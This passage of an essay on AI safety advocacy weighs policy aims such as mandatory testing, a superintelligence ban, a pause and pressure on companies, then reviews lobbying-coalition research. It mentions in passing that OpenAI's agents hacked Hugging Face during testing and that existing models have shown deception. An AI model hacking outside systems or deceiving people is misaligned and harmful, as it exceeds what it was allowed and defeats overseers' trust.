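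A test at release can also come too late, as when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. On behalf of the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026) therefore calls for more than release tests, including a licence before development starts and another before release. New York's RAISE Act deals with a small part of the problem by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

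Companies may want something in return for accepting inspectors. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, welcomes Anthropic's and OpenAI's offers to let inspectors in, but warns governments not to give the companies a liability shield (protection from lawsuits over the harm they cause). A campaign for testing needs to decide early whether it would accept that trade. If the tests turned out weak, a shield would leave the public worse off than before.

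### A ban on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a 30-word statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that companies could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* lists Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, among the signatories.

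The conditions helped attract such a range of people, but they also left room for different readings. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed, wrote that the statement was not a ban in the usual sense, only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The statement also does not specify who would decide whether scientists agree or the public approves. In March 2026, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* repeated the demand with the same two conditions and brought in organisations such as the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Its many other demands include off-switches and criminal penalties for some executives, according to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

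Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar turned the idea into a bill on 23 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave it little chance in a Republican Congress that had failed to agree even on milder rules.

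The bill is stricter than the statement because its ban is permanent, with no conditions for lifting it. Some likely allies did not fully back it. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI and had signed the conservatives' letter on testing, praised the two legislators but wanted "a more measured approach".

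Any such law needs a way to recognise superintelligence before it exists. Sanders and Casar define it as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Regulators could not safely wait for proof that a system meets this definition, so the bill also bans systems with certain warning signs, such as the ability to deceive people, to modify their own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. This makes the ban easier to enforce but also much wider. Researchers have observed deception in existing models, so a strict reading could cover products on sale now.

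### A pause or an international slowdown

PauseAI wants governments worldwide to stop companies from developing the most powerful models until they can build them safely. Supporters think this is enforceable because training such models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies make. A common objection is that researchers would keep improving their algorithms during the pause. When it ended, developers could combine the better algorithms with all the chips they had, and the next models might be far more capable than anyone expected. One proposed remedy is to raise the permitted amount of computing on a fixed schedule, so that progress comes in smaller steps.

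The Team Human campaign, which began on 3 October 2026, asks for a slowdown instead of a stop. Its *Keep Humans in Control of AI* proposes that governments track AI chips, restrict how and when companies build new systems, and set up a watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The campaign wants the United States and China to slow down together, because a country that slowed down alone would fall behind.

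Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube* (2026) cautions that the campaign's 300 million subscriptions are not 300 million different people, and that subscribers have not signed anything by following a channel. The creators took no money for signing, although the Center for AI Safety separately sponsors some AI safety videos. They signed for different reasons, with one mentioning the Hugging Face hack, another the environment and a third misinformation.

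Staff at AI companies have asked for something milder. In July, more than 1,100 of them urged the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI research if it starts to get out of control. By 6 October the number had reached 1,386. Shivam stresses in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* that they were not asking for a pause. Their main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, with less and less human involvement.

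Company leaders mean something different by a slowdown. In 2023, when models could not yet act on their own for long, Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought slowing down made little sense. By September 2026 he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. But The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* quotes him as saying that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted companies to take enough time over safety, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. A government could do all that he asked without meeting any of PauseAI's demands.

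Only the American and Chinese governments could slow down the leading developers, and both have rejected a slowdown. Trump called for no guardrail except a strong and smart president. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on the same day a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the American debate fear-mongering. The 22 leaders who called for mandatory testing did not ask for a slowdown either, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. In November Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but the agreement did not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

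A global slowdown is the furthest of these aims from success, but campaigners can ask individual governments for steps towards it. Brakel wants countries to invest in technology for verifying how AI chips are used, since the United States and China are unlikely to sign a deal without a way to detect cheating. A minister could approve that spending without waiting for a treaty. Brakel also wants governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement at once.

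### Pressure on companies

Some advocates would rather pressure companies directly, as animal welfare groups do. A group such as The Humane League asks a food company to make one change by a fixed date, such as no longer buying eggs from caged hens. If the company refuses, the group protests and publicises how the hens live until the company gives in. It then turns to a competitor, which can no longer say the change is impossible. The method works best on companies that care about their image and can meet the demand cheaply.

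The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, set out in 2024 to apply this approach to AI. PauseAI tried something similar with Google. Google had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to be open about the risks of its models, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 weeks before publishing a safety report. PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office, and 60 British parliamentarians signed its open letter accusing the company of breaking its promise. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The promise gave campaigners a clear standard to hold Google to, but they could not enforce it.

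AI companies have little reason to accept burdensome demands when the public is not paying attention. In September 2026 the public was paying attention, and companies quickly made concessions. Amodei offered outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Sam Altman of OpenAI matched the offer within hours. Animal welfare campaigners hope for this kind of chain reaction, although no organised campaign started this one.

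Campaigners also cannot get a slowdown by collecting a promise from each company, because competitors that agree to slow down together may be breaking antitrust law, which forbids agreements that restrict competition. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of making such an agreement. Under the White House accord, the companies will meet regularly to set safety standards, and the Center for AI Safety thinks this might count as government permission to cooperate. Until that is clear, pressure on companies is better suited to demands that each can meet alone, such as letting inspectors in.

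### Votes against data centres

Local campaigns against data centres have the best electoral record of any AI campaign. On 3 November 2026, by CNBC's count, Americans voted on 41 measures in ten states to restrict data centres. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. The Los Angeles Times describes a recent poll in which 53 per cent of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41 per cent a year earlier.

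Voters could achieve this aim themselves, and the result would be known the next morning. But a developer can meet most residents' objections without making AI any safer. It could pay for its own power supply, recycle its cooling water and build on an old industrial site. If residents then dropped their opposition, an AI safety group that had joined them to slow AI down would lose its allies and gain nothing. The votes are more useful to such a group as proof that people will turn out against AI companies.

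### Do these aims suit a mass movement?

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Leicht argued that AI safety is a bad subject for a mass campaign. Leicht thinks people join a movement for a specific demand and judge it by whether that demand is met. If the leaders change the demand, many members feel betrayed and the movement may split. But useful AI policies have to change because the technology does. The right rules depend, for instance, on how good Chinese models are and on how much computing goes into training a model compared with running it. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, would now be demanding something unworkable.

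Leicht also thinks the policies that experts can already recommend, such as transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers, are too modest to rally anyone. The campaign for Britain to leave the European Union had one huge goal that people could support for many reasons, and AI safety had no comparable goal.

Success would also be hard to see, because nobody can observe the risk of extinction falling. Road safety campaigners, by contrast, can count deaths, so they can move from seat belts to speed limits and still show their supporters that they are pursuing the same end. Some apparent victories in AI safety might even increase the risk of extinction, such as a company keeping its most powerful model for internal use, where outsiders cannot examine it. Leicht expects a movement in this position to cling to outdated demands or drift towards more popular grievances. Politicians could then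 satisfy it with laws that sound tough on AI but do little about the worst dangers.

Supporters of a pause reply that their demand is simple and doesn't depend on technical details. They say the public only has to tell companies to stop until they can show their systems are safe, and experts and legislators can work out the rules. They also oppose waiting until AI is almost dangerous enough, because nobody knows exactly where that point lies and winning a pause could take years. The demand is also popular. In 2023 YouGov found that 58 to 61 per cent of American adults supported a pause, depending on the wording, though the research group Rethink Priorities repeated the poll and got 51 per cent. Team Human cites a 2026 poll in which 68 per cent backed a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

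This is a good answer to Leicht's claim that there is no large goal to rally people around. It is less convincing on whether the goal will stay stable. The Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in 2023, a ban on superintelligence in 2025 and a halt to recursive self-improvement in 2026. A think tank can make such changes with a press release, but a volunteer movement might find them much harder. The word "pause" has lasted partly because it doesn't specify what should stop or when it could restart.

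AI risk has also become more visible. The hack of Hugging Face showed millions of people that the danger was growing, and California's incident reports may eventually provide a count comparable to that of road deaths. That count would be a rough guide at best. It could rise because companies had become more honest, and a year without incidents would not show that the next model was safe.

Advocates who focus on lobbying reject a different part of the argument. They think researchers have already designed good policies, many of which remain in reports because no organisation is promoting them. The three state laws partly support this view, since they passed without a mass movement and use computing-power thresholds that go back to SB 1047. But a policy can look more finished than it is. CeSIA, the French think tank, has been working on "red lines", meaning risks that no developer may create.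 AI companies accepted the principle in Seoul in 2024, but the lines were still too vague for a regulator to apply.

Leicht still wants advocates to seek some public support. He recommends a variety of smaller organisations, each speaking for one group of people on the AI issue that affects them most. Artists might campaign on copyright, and workers on their jobs. His model is Encode, which speaks for young people and made progress with legislation against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Such groups would be harder for other causes to take over, and their mistakes would do less damage to AI safety organisations. However, artists who win on copyright have no particular reason to go on to campaign about loss of control. Some groups do widen their concerns. Encode began in 2020 by campaigning against biased algorithms in the justice system, and later took up catastrophic risk and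 helped to sponsor both of California's bills.

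## Issues with few advocates and issues with many

An advocacy group's choice of aim affects how many allies and opponents it has, and who they are. Perhaps only two or three company lawyers will care if the group wants a state to change the form AI developers use to report accidents. If it wants Congress to leave state AI laws alone, it will work alongside unions and child safety groups, and against some of the richest companies in the world.

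An official who hears from three organisations can read everything they send, but one who hears from three hundred has to take shortcuts, such as looking at who supports a proposal. A small team of specialists with a good memo therefore has a fair chance of influencing officials on an issue with few advocates, and a much poorer chance on an issue with many.

### How lobbyists spread themselves across issues

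Most policy issues attract few organisations. In *Interest Niches and Policy Bandwagons*, Baumgartner and Leech (2001) drew a random sample of 137 issues from about 19,000 reports that lobbyists had to file with the US government in 1996. The median issue attracted 15 organisations. Twenty-three issues attracted only one, including some of wide importance, such as how to handle caesium waste. Changes to the student loan system attracted no more than five. Four issues, including the defence budget, attracted more than 500 each. The busiest 5 per cent of issues accounted for over 45 per cent of the lobbying, and the quieter half for less than 3 per cent.

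An issue's importance only partly explains how many groups lobby on it. Every seat on the Supreme Court carries the same powers, yet the number of groups that campaigned over a nominee in the 1980s and 1990s ranged from 39 to 145. Baumgartner and Leech think lobbyists take their cues from each other. Supporters and opponents both join in when an issue seems to be advancing, but potential allies stay away when it seems hopeless, which makes it more likely to fail. The number of advocates at the start of a campaign is therefore a poor guide to the number at the end.

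Businesses are the largest group both on issues with few advocates and on issues with many. The table shows each group as a percentage of all the organisations active on issues of each size.

| Type of organisation | Issues with 1 or 2 organisations | Issues with 3 to 10 | Issues with 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 49 | 38 | 43 |
| Trade and professional associations | 20 | 29 | 22 |
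| Government bodies | 24 | 7 | 14 |
| Universities, hospitals and similar institutions | 2 | 11 | 9 |
| Citizen groups and nonprofits | 2 | 11 | 9 |
| Unions | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Baumgartner and Leech found it troubling that citizens and workers had almost no voice on the quietest issues. The 32 issues in the first column had 41 participants in total, including one citizen group or nonprofit and one union. These numbers are small, and on issues with three to ten participants, citizen groups had about the same share as on the crowded ones. The reports also left out protests, press campaigns and organisations that spent less than $20,500 on lobbying in six months, so they understate what citizen groups do.

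The gap probably exists because businesses can afford to follow small issues and most other organisations can't. A lobbyist for a large union told the researchers that half its lobbying staff had spent more than a year on the single question of trade relations with China. An AI safety group that follows a very quiet issue may therefore be the only participant without a commercial interest in it. The group may also get a lot done, because a request for a few lines of legislative text meets little resistance when nobody else is asking for anything.

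### Junk's study of 122 coalitions

Political scientists had long known that lobbyists form alliances with unlikely partners, but not when this helps them succeed. *When Diversity Works* (Junk, 2019) examined 122 coalitions that lobbied on 50 policy issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The issues included electricity prices, the retirement age and spending on development aid. The study compared coalitions that united different kinds of interest with coalitions of similar organisations, to see which were more likely to get the policy they wanted.

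The 50 issues came from a larger research project, which selected them from national opinion polls between 2005 and 2010. Romeijn (2020) used the same issues in *What's the issue?* and describes how the project found the people lobbying on them. Assistants read every article about each issue in two of the country's major newspapers, looked through formal consultations and parliamentary hearings, and interviewed civil servants who had worked on the issues. They followed each issue for four years after the poll, or until the policy changed. They found 1,410 advocates, including companies and individual experts, and 478 of them completed a survey about what they had done.

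Junk's argument depends on three measures. Diversity is the range of social and economic interests in a coalition, so an environmental charity and a business association make a more diverse coalition than ten environmental charities. Advocacy salience is the amount of attention an issue gets from lobbyists, which can be high even when newspapers and voters ignore the issue. Lobbying success is how closely the outcome matched what the coalition wanted.

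To measure success, Romeijn's coders recorded whether each advocate wanted the policy to change. They then checked parliamentary minutes, laws and press reports to see whether it had changed, and confirmed the answer with civil servants. Advocates scored one if the outcome matched their position and zero if it did not. Romeijn avoids calling this influence because someone who opposes a reform that never happens scores the same as someone who gets a reform passed, even if the opponent contributed nothing to the outcome.

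Junk found that diverse coalitions did significantly better than uniform ones on issues with many advocates, but worse on issues with few. Junk's summary of the study gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so a campaign can't use it to decide how many dissimilar partners to recruit or what number of advocates counts as many.

Part of Junk's explanation is that when many organisations care about a decision, a minister who sides with a narrow interest can expect opposition from the others. If a business association and a charity back the same proposal, they show the minister that some likely opponents have already settled their differences. When few organisations care, the minister has little opposition to fear, so this reassurance matters less.

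Coalition members with different interests also find it hard to agree on a text, and each may hope that the others will do most of the work. They risk their reputations too, since a charity's donors may dislike seeing it next to an industry lobby. Strong competition from outside gives members a reason to accept these problems and work together properly. Without it, they face the same problems and get few of the benefits of a broad alliance.

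The two explanations lead to different advice. If officials respond mainly to the range of supporters, a letter signed by many different kinds of organisations may be enough. If diverse coalitions win because their members work harder under pressure, the signatures will achieve little unless the organisations also lend staff and contacts. Junk's main result fits both explanations, so it doesn't show which matters more.

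Officials may also have reason to distrust a united front. In *Information collusion in lobbying coalitions*, Dodyk (2024) builds a mathematical model in which two groups with moderately different goals can each pay for a study of whether a proposal would work. If they lobby separately, they compete for the official's approval, which pushes them to reveal what they know. If they unite behind one proposal, they can show the official a favourable study and hide an unfavourable one, and the official cannot tell whether one was hidden.

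Dodyk's illustrative values show when this works. A proposal starts with a 25 per cent chance of being good. A favourable study raises the chance to 60 per cent and an unfavourable one lowers it to 10 per cent. Two favourable studies therefore raise it to about 87 per cent, while knowing only that at least one of two was favourable raises it to about 51 per cent. If the official's alternative has a 40 per cent chance of being good, the coalition can hide an unfavourable result and still win. If the alternative has a 70 per cent chance, the coalition needs two favourable results, and the official benefits from the groups' cooperation. This is a theory, not a finding about real coalitions, but Dodyk points out that researchers have generally assumed, without testing, that coalitions pool their information.

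### How far Junk's result applies to AI campaigns

Junk observed existing coalitions, which had chosen their own partners. A popular proposal attracts more kinds of supporter and is also more likely to pass, so a diverse coalition can look effective when its diversity only reflects the proposal's popularity. But popularity alone would also make diverse coalitions look effective on issues with few advocates, and they did worse there, which makes this problem less serious. The reasons organisations team up may still differ between issues with few advocates and issues with many. On an issue with few advocates, a group might look for unlikely partners only once its proposal is in trouble.

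The sample also has few obscure issues, because pollsters seldom ask the public about subjects like caesium waste. Romeijn acknowledges a concern that polled issues are more prominent than average. The project reduced the problem by choosing issues with different amounts of media coverage, but even its less prominent issues probably drew more lobbyists than the Washington issues on which only one lobbyist worked.

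Most of the coalitions in the project were small. Advocates who said they had joined a formal coalition named an average of 3.5 partners, though they may have left some out because they had to type in the names. The study is therefore better evidence about adding a few dissimilar partners to a small group than about building an alliance of a hundred organisations.

None of the evidence comes from AI policy or from the United States. In four of the five countries, governments traditionally bargain with organised employers and unions, and officials there may be especially used to seeking agreement between different interests. American research has found a different pattern on quiet issues. Maxwell School's *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2021) reports a study by Maraam Dwidar of nearly 350 federal agency rules. Agencies in the study also favoured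 diverse coalitions, but coalitions had more influence when few people were paying attention.

In *Signal Rockets in a Crowd*, a related paper on the same 50 issues, Junk found that coalitions with more business members and coalitions with more resources were also more likely to succeed when many advocates were active. AI companies can build such coalitions more easily than their critics can. A safety group that broadens its coalition by recruiting a union and a church may improve its chances but still face an industry alliance with these other advantages.

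Junk's result helps explain why studies disagree about whether coalitions increase influence. In *Lobbying coalitions and their determinants*, Pritoni, Bitonti and Montalbano reviewed 80 articles and note that some studies find that groups in coalitions do better, while others find that they do worse. If diverse alliances help on some issues and hurt on others, studies of different issues will disagree.

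### Getting heard in a crowded field

Organisations have a harder time in a crowded field, even before anyone decides on a policy. Some political scientists explain this with population ecology, a theory borrowed from biology. Animals that live in the same place and eat the same food limit each other's numbers. Interest groups that work on the same policy similarly compete for officials' time, and a group can survive by finding a niche that few others occupy.

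Hanegraaff, van der Ploeg and Berkhout (2020), in *Standing in a Crowded Room*, tested the idea with surveys of more than 3,000 organisations in Belgium, the Netherlands, Slovenia and Lithuania. Groups had less access to policymakers in fields with more groups, and the size of the difference depended on how specialised they were. The pattern also differed between the two western countries, where interest groups have a long history, and the two eastern ones, where most are younger. Policymakers may ignore the advice of groups they speak to, so the study doesn't show whether groups in crowded fields are less likely to get the policies they want.

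For an AI safety group, specialising could mean becoming the organisation that officials call about one subject, such as tracking AI chips or investigating incidents. Leicht recommends a similar approach in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*. He complains that most safety groups comment on the same wide range of topics, and would like some to concentrate on, say, AI agents or cyberattacks. A group that warns about a danger early can point to its record once the danger becomes obvious, but it loses credibility if the danger never arrives.

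The main alternative is to join forces. In *A Valiant, but Futile Strategy?*, a study of interest groups in central and eastern Europe, Dobbins and Labanino argue that standing out becomes harder as the number of groups grows, which makes lobbying together attractive. In the research that Pritoni and colleagues reviewed, 10 of 16 tests supported the idea that groups facing more competition or other outside threats are more likely to form coalitions, and 6 of 7 supported the idea that prominent or disputed issues bring groups together. These tests don't show whether cooperating helped the groups.

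Poor organisations seem to gain the most from cooperation. In *Success through cooperation* (Junk, 2019), another study of the same 50 issues, advocates who shared information, coordinated their strategies or campaigned together had more influence than those who worked alone. The benefit was clearest for advocates who spent little or moderate amounts on the issue, and faded among the biggest spenders. Spending more helped advocates who worked mostly alone, but made less difference to those who cooperated closely, presumably because partners were in effect sharing their resources. Junk measured perceived influence, which is weaker evidence than comparing demands with outcomes, since people can misjudge their own importance.

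A volunteer group that can't afford a lobbyist therefore has more to gain from a coalition than a wealthy research institute does. The institute may still have good reasons to join. Junk suggests that powerful organisations may want to improve their image by working with less privileged ones, or may expect help in return on another issue.

### A few safety organisations or many

An AI safety group can also have few allies on its own side, even on an issue with many advocates. In July 2026 Leicht argued that this shortage was about to become dangerous because a large amount of money was coming. Many employees of AI companies care about safety and would become rich when their companies went public. Those who wanted to spend their money on politics would find only a few organisations in Washington with experienced staff and good contacts.

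Leicht thinks a small cluster of similar groups is easy to oppose. Critics can describe it as one interest with one set of donors and raise money to fight it. They don't need to match its spending, because an attempt to buy influence is much less effective once people are talking about it. His example is the 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. The network around Public First, which favours regulation, spent heavily to elect Alex Bores, and Leading the Future spent heavily to stop him. Micah Lasher, the favourite from the start, won. According to Leicht, fights like this have led party leaders in Congress to encourage members not to take a position on AI.

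When an issue has only a few advocacy groups and they are all similar, few politicians will find one they want to work with. A Republican outsider may be curious about AI safety but won't want a donor with roots in the Democratic establishment. A moderate who likes technology companies might support a narrow rule for the most powerful models but avoid the usual advocates of regulation. A left-wing populist may be happy to talk about the danger, but not with anyone connected to an AI company. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so a major AI law will probably need supporters from several of these camps.

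Similar groups also suffer from each other's failures. Leicht's example in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* is SB 1047, a California safety bill that some safety organisations gambled on. When it failed, most of the others suffered too because politicians saw them all as one movement. Leicht wants organisations that have different politics and donors and are willing to disagree in public. One might speak to national security conservatives while another campaigns for a pause. If one had a scandal or backed a bad bill, the others could credibly say they had nothing to do with it.

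The case for concentrating donations, as Leicht presents it, is that in American politics today Democrats will lead on technology regulation, and no Democrat can win an election or build a majority against unions, child safety groups, industry and public opinion. On this view, safety donors should accept those alliances, work out where a decision can be won, and put all their money there, because spreading it over groups that appeal to every camp would waste it.

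Founding many new groups also has practical drawbacks. Leicht himself says that Washington distrusts newcomers, that a new organisation needs time to test its message, and that few people can run one well. Ten new groups might therefore end up with ten weak teams. Among the education campaigns in the 50CAN study, the better-funded ones won more often, though at a higher cost per win. Ten groups may also make ten different requests, leaving a lawmaker who wants to act on AI safety with no clear way to satisfy them.

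Leicht replies that money matters most at the beginning, when it pays for finding a message that suits a particular kind of politician and persuading the first few to adopt it. After that, extra money mostly goes into election fights, and even $19 million was not enough to elect a strong candidate in New York. He also doubts that anyone knows the best policy yet. If every group backs the same plan and the plan is wrong, the movement could win in Congress and still fail to make AI safer.

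The New York race is weak evidence for either side, because the favourite won and nobody knows what would have happened without the spending. Leicht also admits to a bias, since he liked the Great American AI Act, the draft that combined federal safety rules with preemption, and the main safety groups attacked it. But his point about access to politicians is convincing. A group with mostly Democratic donors could hardly have sent the letter in which conservatives asked President Trump for compulsory testing. The letter is better evidence of access than of success, because Trump's order was weaker than they wanted.

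Junk's work partly supports Leicht's advice. She measures a coalition's diversity by the kinds of interest in it, so ten safety groups with the same outlook would add almost nothing, while one group of security conservatives or evangelical Christians could add a lot. But her work also complicates his advice, because a broad coalition impresses officials when they can see its members are united, whereas Leicht's groups protect each other by being visibly separate. Organisations can get some of both benefits if they keep their own names, donors and opinions, and sign joint letters only on the particular questions where they agree.

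### Two examples: a reporting rule and the moratorium

A state agency might have to decide what counts as an AI incident and how much detail a developer must report. Nobody has counted the organisations that would take part, but there would probably be few, mainly developers and their trade associations, because the question is technical and gives most people nothing to support or oppose.

An AI safety group can start by taking part in discussions of such a rule, since it may be the only participant with no product to sell. Junk's result suggests that it should work with a few organisations that understand the subject, such as other safety groups and researchers who study accidents. They can agree quickly on exact wording. A union might reasonably want companies to report job losses as well, and a parents' group might want reports on chatbots and children. Each addition would take time to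 negotiate and give developers another reason to object.

Dwidar's findings complicate this advice, and because they come from American agencies, they fit this example better than findings from European national politics. But Dwidar studied comments that several organisations had signed together, a form of cooperation that takes little effort. The safety group could write its comment with a few specialists and then offer the finished text to an insurer, a union or a consumer group. Any that accepted it unchanged would add breadth with little extra work. If they wanted to rewrite it, the specialists could send it without them.

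The proposed moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 was an issue with many advocates. It affected every state with an AI law and every company that wanted to avoid such laws, and it touched child safety, jobs and copyright as well as catastrophic risk. Leicht describes the alliance against it as almost impossibly broad, including both loyal Democrats and admirers of the right-wing website Breitbart. Junk's study suggests this was the right kind of coalition for the issue. A senator from either party could find someone familiar among the opponents and would have had trouble dismissing them all as one interest group.

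The moratorium's failure fits Junk's result but is only a weak test of it, because the moratorium's opponents were defending existing laws, and defenders of existing policy tend to win whatever their coalition looks like. The coalition's breadth suited the crowded fight over the moratorium, but it may prevent the coalition from agreeing to preemption in exchange for narrow rules on AI safety, a deal Leicht thinks most members would never accept.

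An issue with few advocates can also come to have many. Once a reporting rule becomes part of a bill like the Great American AI Act, everyone with an opinion on preemption has a reason to fight over it, and a few specialists with a good memo will struggle to protect their wording. They would need allies in unions and parents' groups at short notice. Keeping these groups informed beforehand takes little effort, and they are more likely to help if they already know what the rule is for.

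## How broad a coalition should be

A new partner can broaden a coalition in three ways. A nurses' union that joins a few AI safety groups adds another kind of interest. A conservative think tank may share the groups' worries about AI exactly but know legislators in the other party. A foundation that employs lobbyists adds resources. Every partner also makes agreement harder, because it will refuse to support some of what the others want, and somebody has to spend weeks drafting a text that everyone can sign.

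Researchers have mostly studied these kinds of breadth separately and found different results for each. Junk found that coalitions combining different kinds of interest did better on crowded issues and worse on quiet ones. That finding doesn't show whether a group of Democrats should look for Republican allies, or whether a poor group should look for a rich one.

### Different kinds of interest: comments on federal rules

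When an American federal agency plans a rule, it publishes a draft and invites comments. It has to respond to them when it issues the final version, and organisations it ignores can sue. Maraam Dwidar studied nearly 350 rules that about 90 agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015. The study used the comments to identify which organisations lobbied together, since organisations that work together sign the same comment.

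In a podcast interview, Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019), Dwidar said she measured a coalition's influence by how much language its comment shared with the agency's final rule. She used this measure because comments often suggest exact wording, which agencies often copy. Before comparing the two texts, she removed headings, footnotes and common words from both.

Agencies favoured diverse coalitions, which combined different kinds of organisation, such as a company like Sony and an advocacy group like the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). They showed no such preference for bipartisan coalitions, such as the ACLU working with the National Rifle Association. According to the Maxwell School, coalitions dominated by business had no advantage either.

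Shared wording is an imperfect sign of influence. A coalition might use phrases the agency already meant to adopt, although Dwidar used statistical controls to reduce this problem. An agency might also copy a coalition's definition of a term but reject its main demand. The result on money is less settled than the one on diversity. Dwidar said in the 2019 interview that richer coalitions had no more influence than others, but the study she published in 2021 found that richer coalitions and larger ones had more. Diverse coalitions had more influence in both accounts.

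Two related studies suggest that a coalition's influence depends partly on who its members are. In *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking*, Dwidar (2021) examined when organisations that represent women, people of colour, Native nations and the poor speak up for members with more than one disadvantage, such as poor women. They did so more often in coalitions, but working in a coalition was not by itself associated with more influence. Coalitions had more influence when their membership was diverse and when they had money. Her doctoral dissertation, *Power to the partner*, used comments from over 12,000 organisations and found that mainstream advocates gained influence from coalitions in general, while advocates for minorities gained it when they had more elite partners.

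AI safety groups don't fit neatly into either category. Some have wealthy donors and staff who used to be officials, while a local volunteer group may have neither. Volunteer groups are probably more like the organisations that needed well-placed partners, and signing a letter with ten other volunteer groups is unlikely to help them much.

Dwidar's later and much larger study, *Power to the Partners* (2025), drew on seven years of research into more than 1,700 coalitions and 20,000 organisations that campaign for social, racial and economic justice in the United States. She again found that coalitions with diverse members succeeded more often. She attributes this partly to the different skills that members bring. Fewer than 30 per cent of social and economic justice organisations have legal staff and only a quarter employ lobbyists, compared with about half of mainstream interest groups in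 each case. An organisation with members but no lawyers can therefore gain a lot from a partner that has lawyers, even if that partner has no members.

In Convergence's *Winning Coalitions Have the Right Kinds of Differences*, Dwidar acknowledges that diverse coalitions have more disagreements, and that partners with more money and standing tend to take the leading positions, which can leave poorer partners out of important decisions. She thinks a clear formal structure helps with both problems. Her article opens with Kansans for Constitutional Freedom, a bipartisan coalition of about 40 organisations that in 2022 defeated an amendment allowing legislators to ban abortion, in a state Donald Trump had won easily. The win is encouraging for people who build broad coalitions, but the members only had to agree that Kansans should vote no.

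### Different kinds of interest: California's bills

California is a useful place to study coalition breadth because its legislative staff write an analysis of every bill and list the organisations that sent letters for or against it. A dataset published in 2026 contains more than 250,000 of these analyses, covering 33,176 bills from 1997 to 2018. AI safety groups have also won one of their few American laws in California.

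The dataset sorts organisations into 14 types, including businesses, unions and groups that represent racial minorities. A bill's diversity score is one minus the sum of the squares of each type's share of its supporters. If three AI safety groups support a bill, they are all of one type, so the score is 0. If a union joins them, the shares are three quarters and one quarter, and the score is 1 − (0.5625 + 0.0625), or about 0.38. Adding a church raises it to 0.56, and adding a business raises it to 0.67. The first dissimilar partner adds twice as much as the second and more than three times as much as the third. This pattern follows from the formula, but it matches the common-sense idea that a legislator notices the first surprising name on a list more than the tenth.

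Bills with more supporters and more diverse supporters were more likely to pass both chambers. Moving from one end of the diversity scale to the other raised the odds by about 20 to 25 per cent, which would take a bill with an even chance of passing to about 55 per cent. Each supporter above the average raised the odds by 1 to 3 per cent. Ten more supporters of any kind would therefore take the same bill to between 52 and 57 per cent, about the same gain as moving across the whole diversity scale.

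Coalitions that were both very large and very diverse gained less than the advantages of size and diversity added together. In a more detailed model, diversity made almost no difference to bills without support from a racial minority group. It helped bills that had such support, but only when the list of supporters was short.

The pattern was different among the quarter of coalitions whose members had most often taken the same side before. Diversity mattered more than size in these coalitions, and minority groups were no longer at a clear disadvantage in those that were both large and diverse. Two bills from 2019 and 2020 to limit police use of force illustrate this, although two bills can differ in many other ways. The one that passed had more than 200 supporters of eight types, and the one that failed had 66 of six types. Asian Americans Advancing Justice backed both, each time alongside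 a large union. It had previously sided 27 times with the union that backed the successful bill, and 13 times with the union that backed the failed one.

All these figures count everyone who took the same side as a coalition, even if they had never spoken to each other. They are therefore evidence about the breadth of a bill's support more than about the benefits of working together. As in Junk's study, a proposal's popularity may explain part of the result. Backers may also recruit more widely when a bill is controversial, which would hide some of the benefit.

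A second California study found a much larger effect. Cohen, Struthers and colleagues (2024), in *Can Low-Cost Advocacy Tactics Advance Legislation?*, examined 1,914 bills on subjects affected by climate change, such as water, energy and farming, between 2001 and 2020. They wanted to know whether letters from organisations that seldom lobby can help a bill through committee, where most failed bills die. They gave each bill a score that combined the number of letters with the range of organisations that sent them:

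score = ln(N + 1) × √(S + 1)

S is the number of supporting letters from organisations that are not major lobbyists. N is the "effective number" of types, which gives less weight to types that sent few of the letters. If six of ten letters come from oil companies and one comes from each of four other types, N is 1 ÷ (0.36 + 0.04), or 2.5, rather than 5. A bill without letters scores 0.

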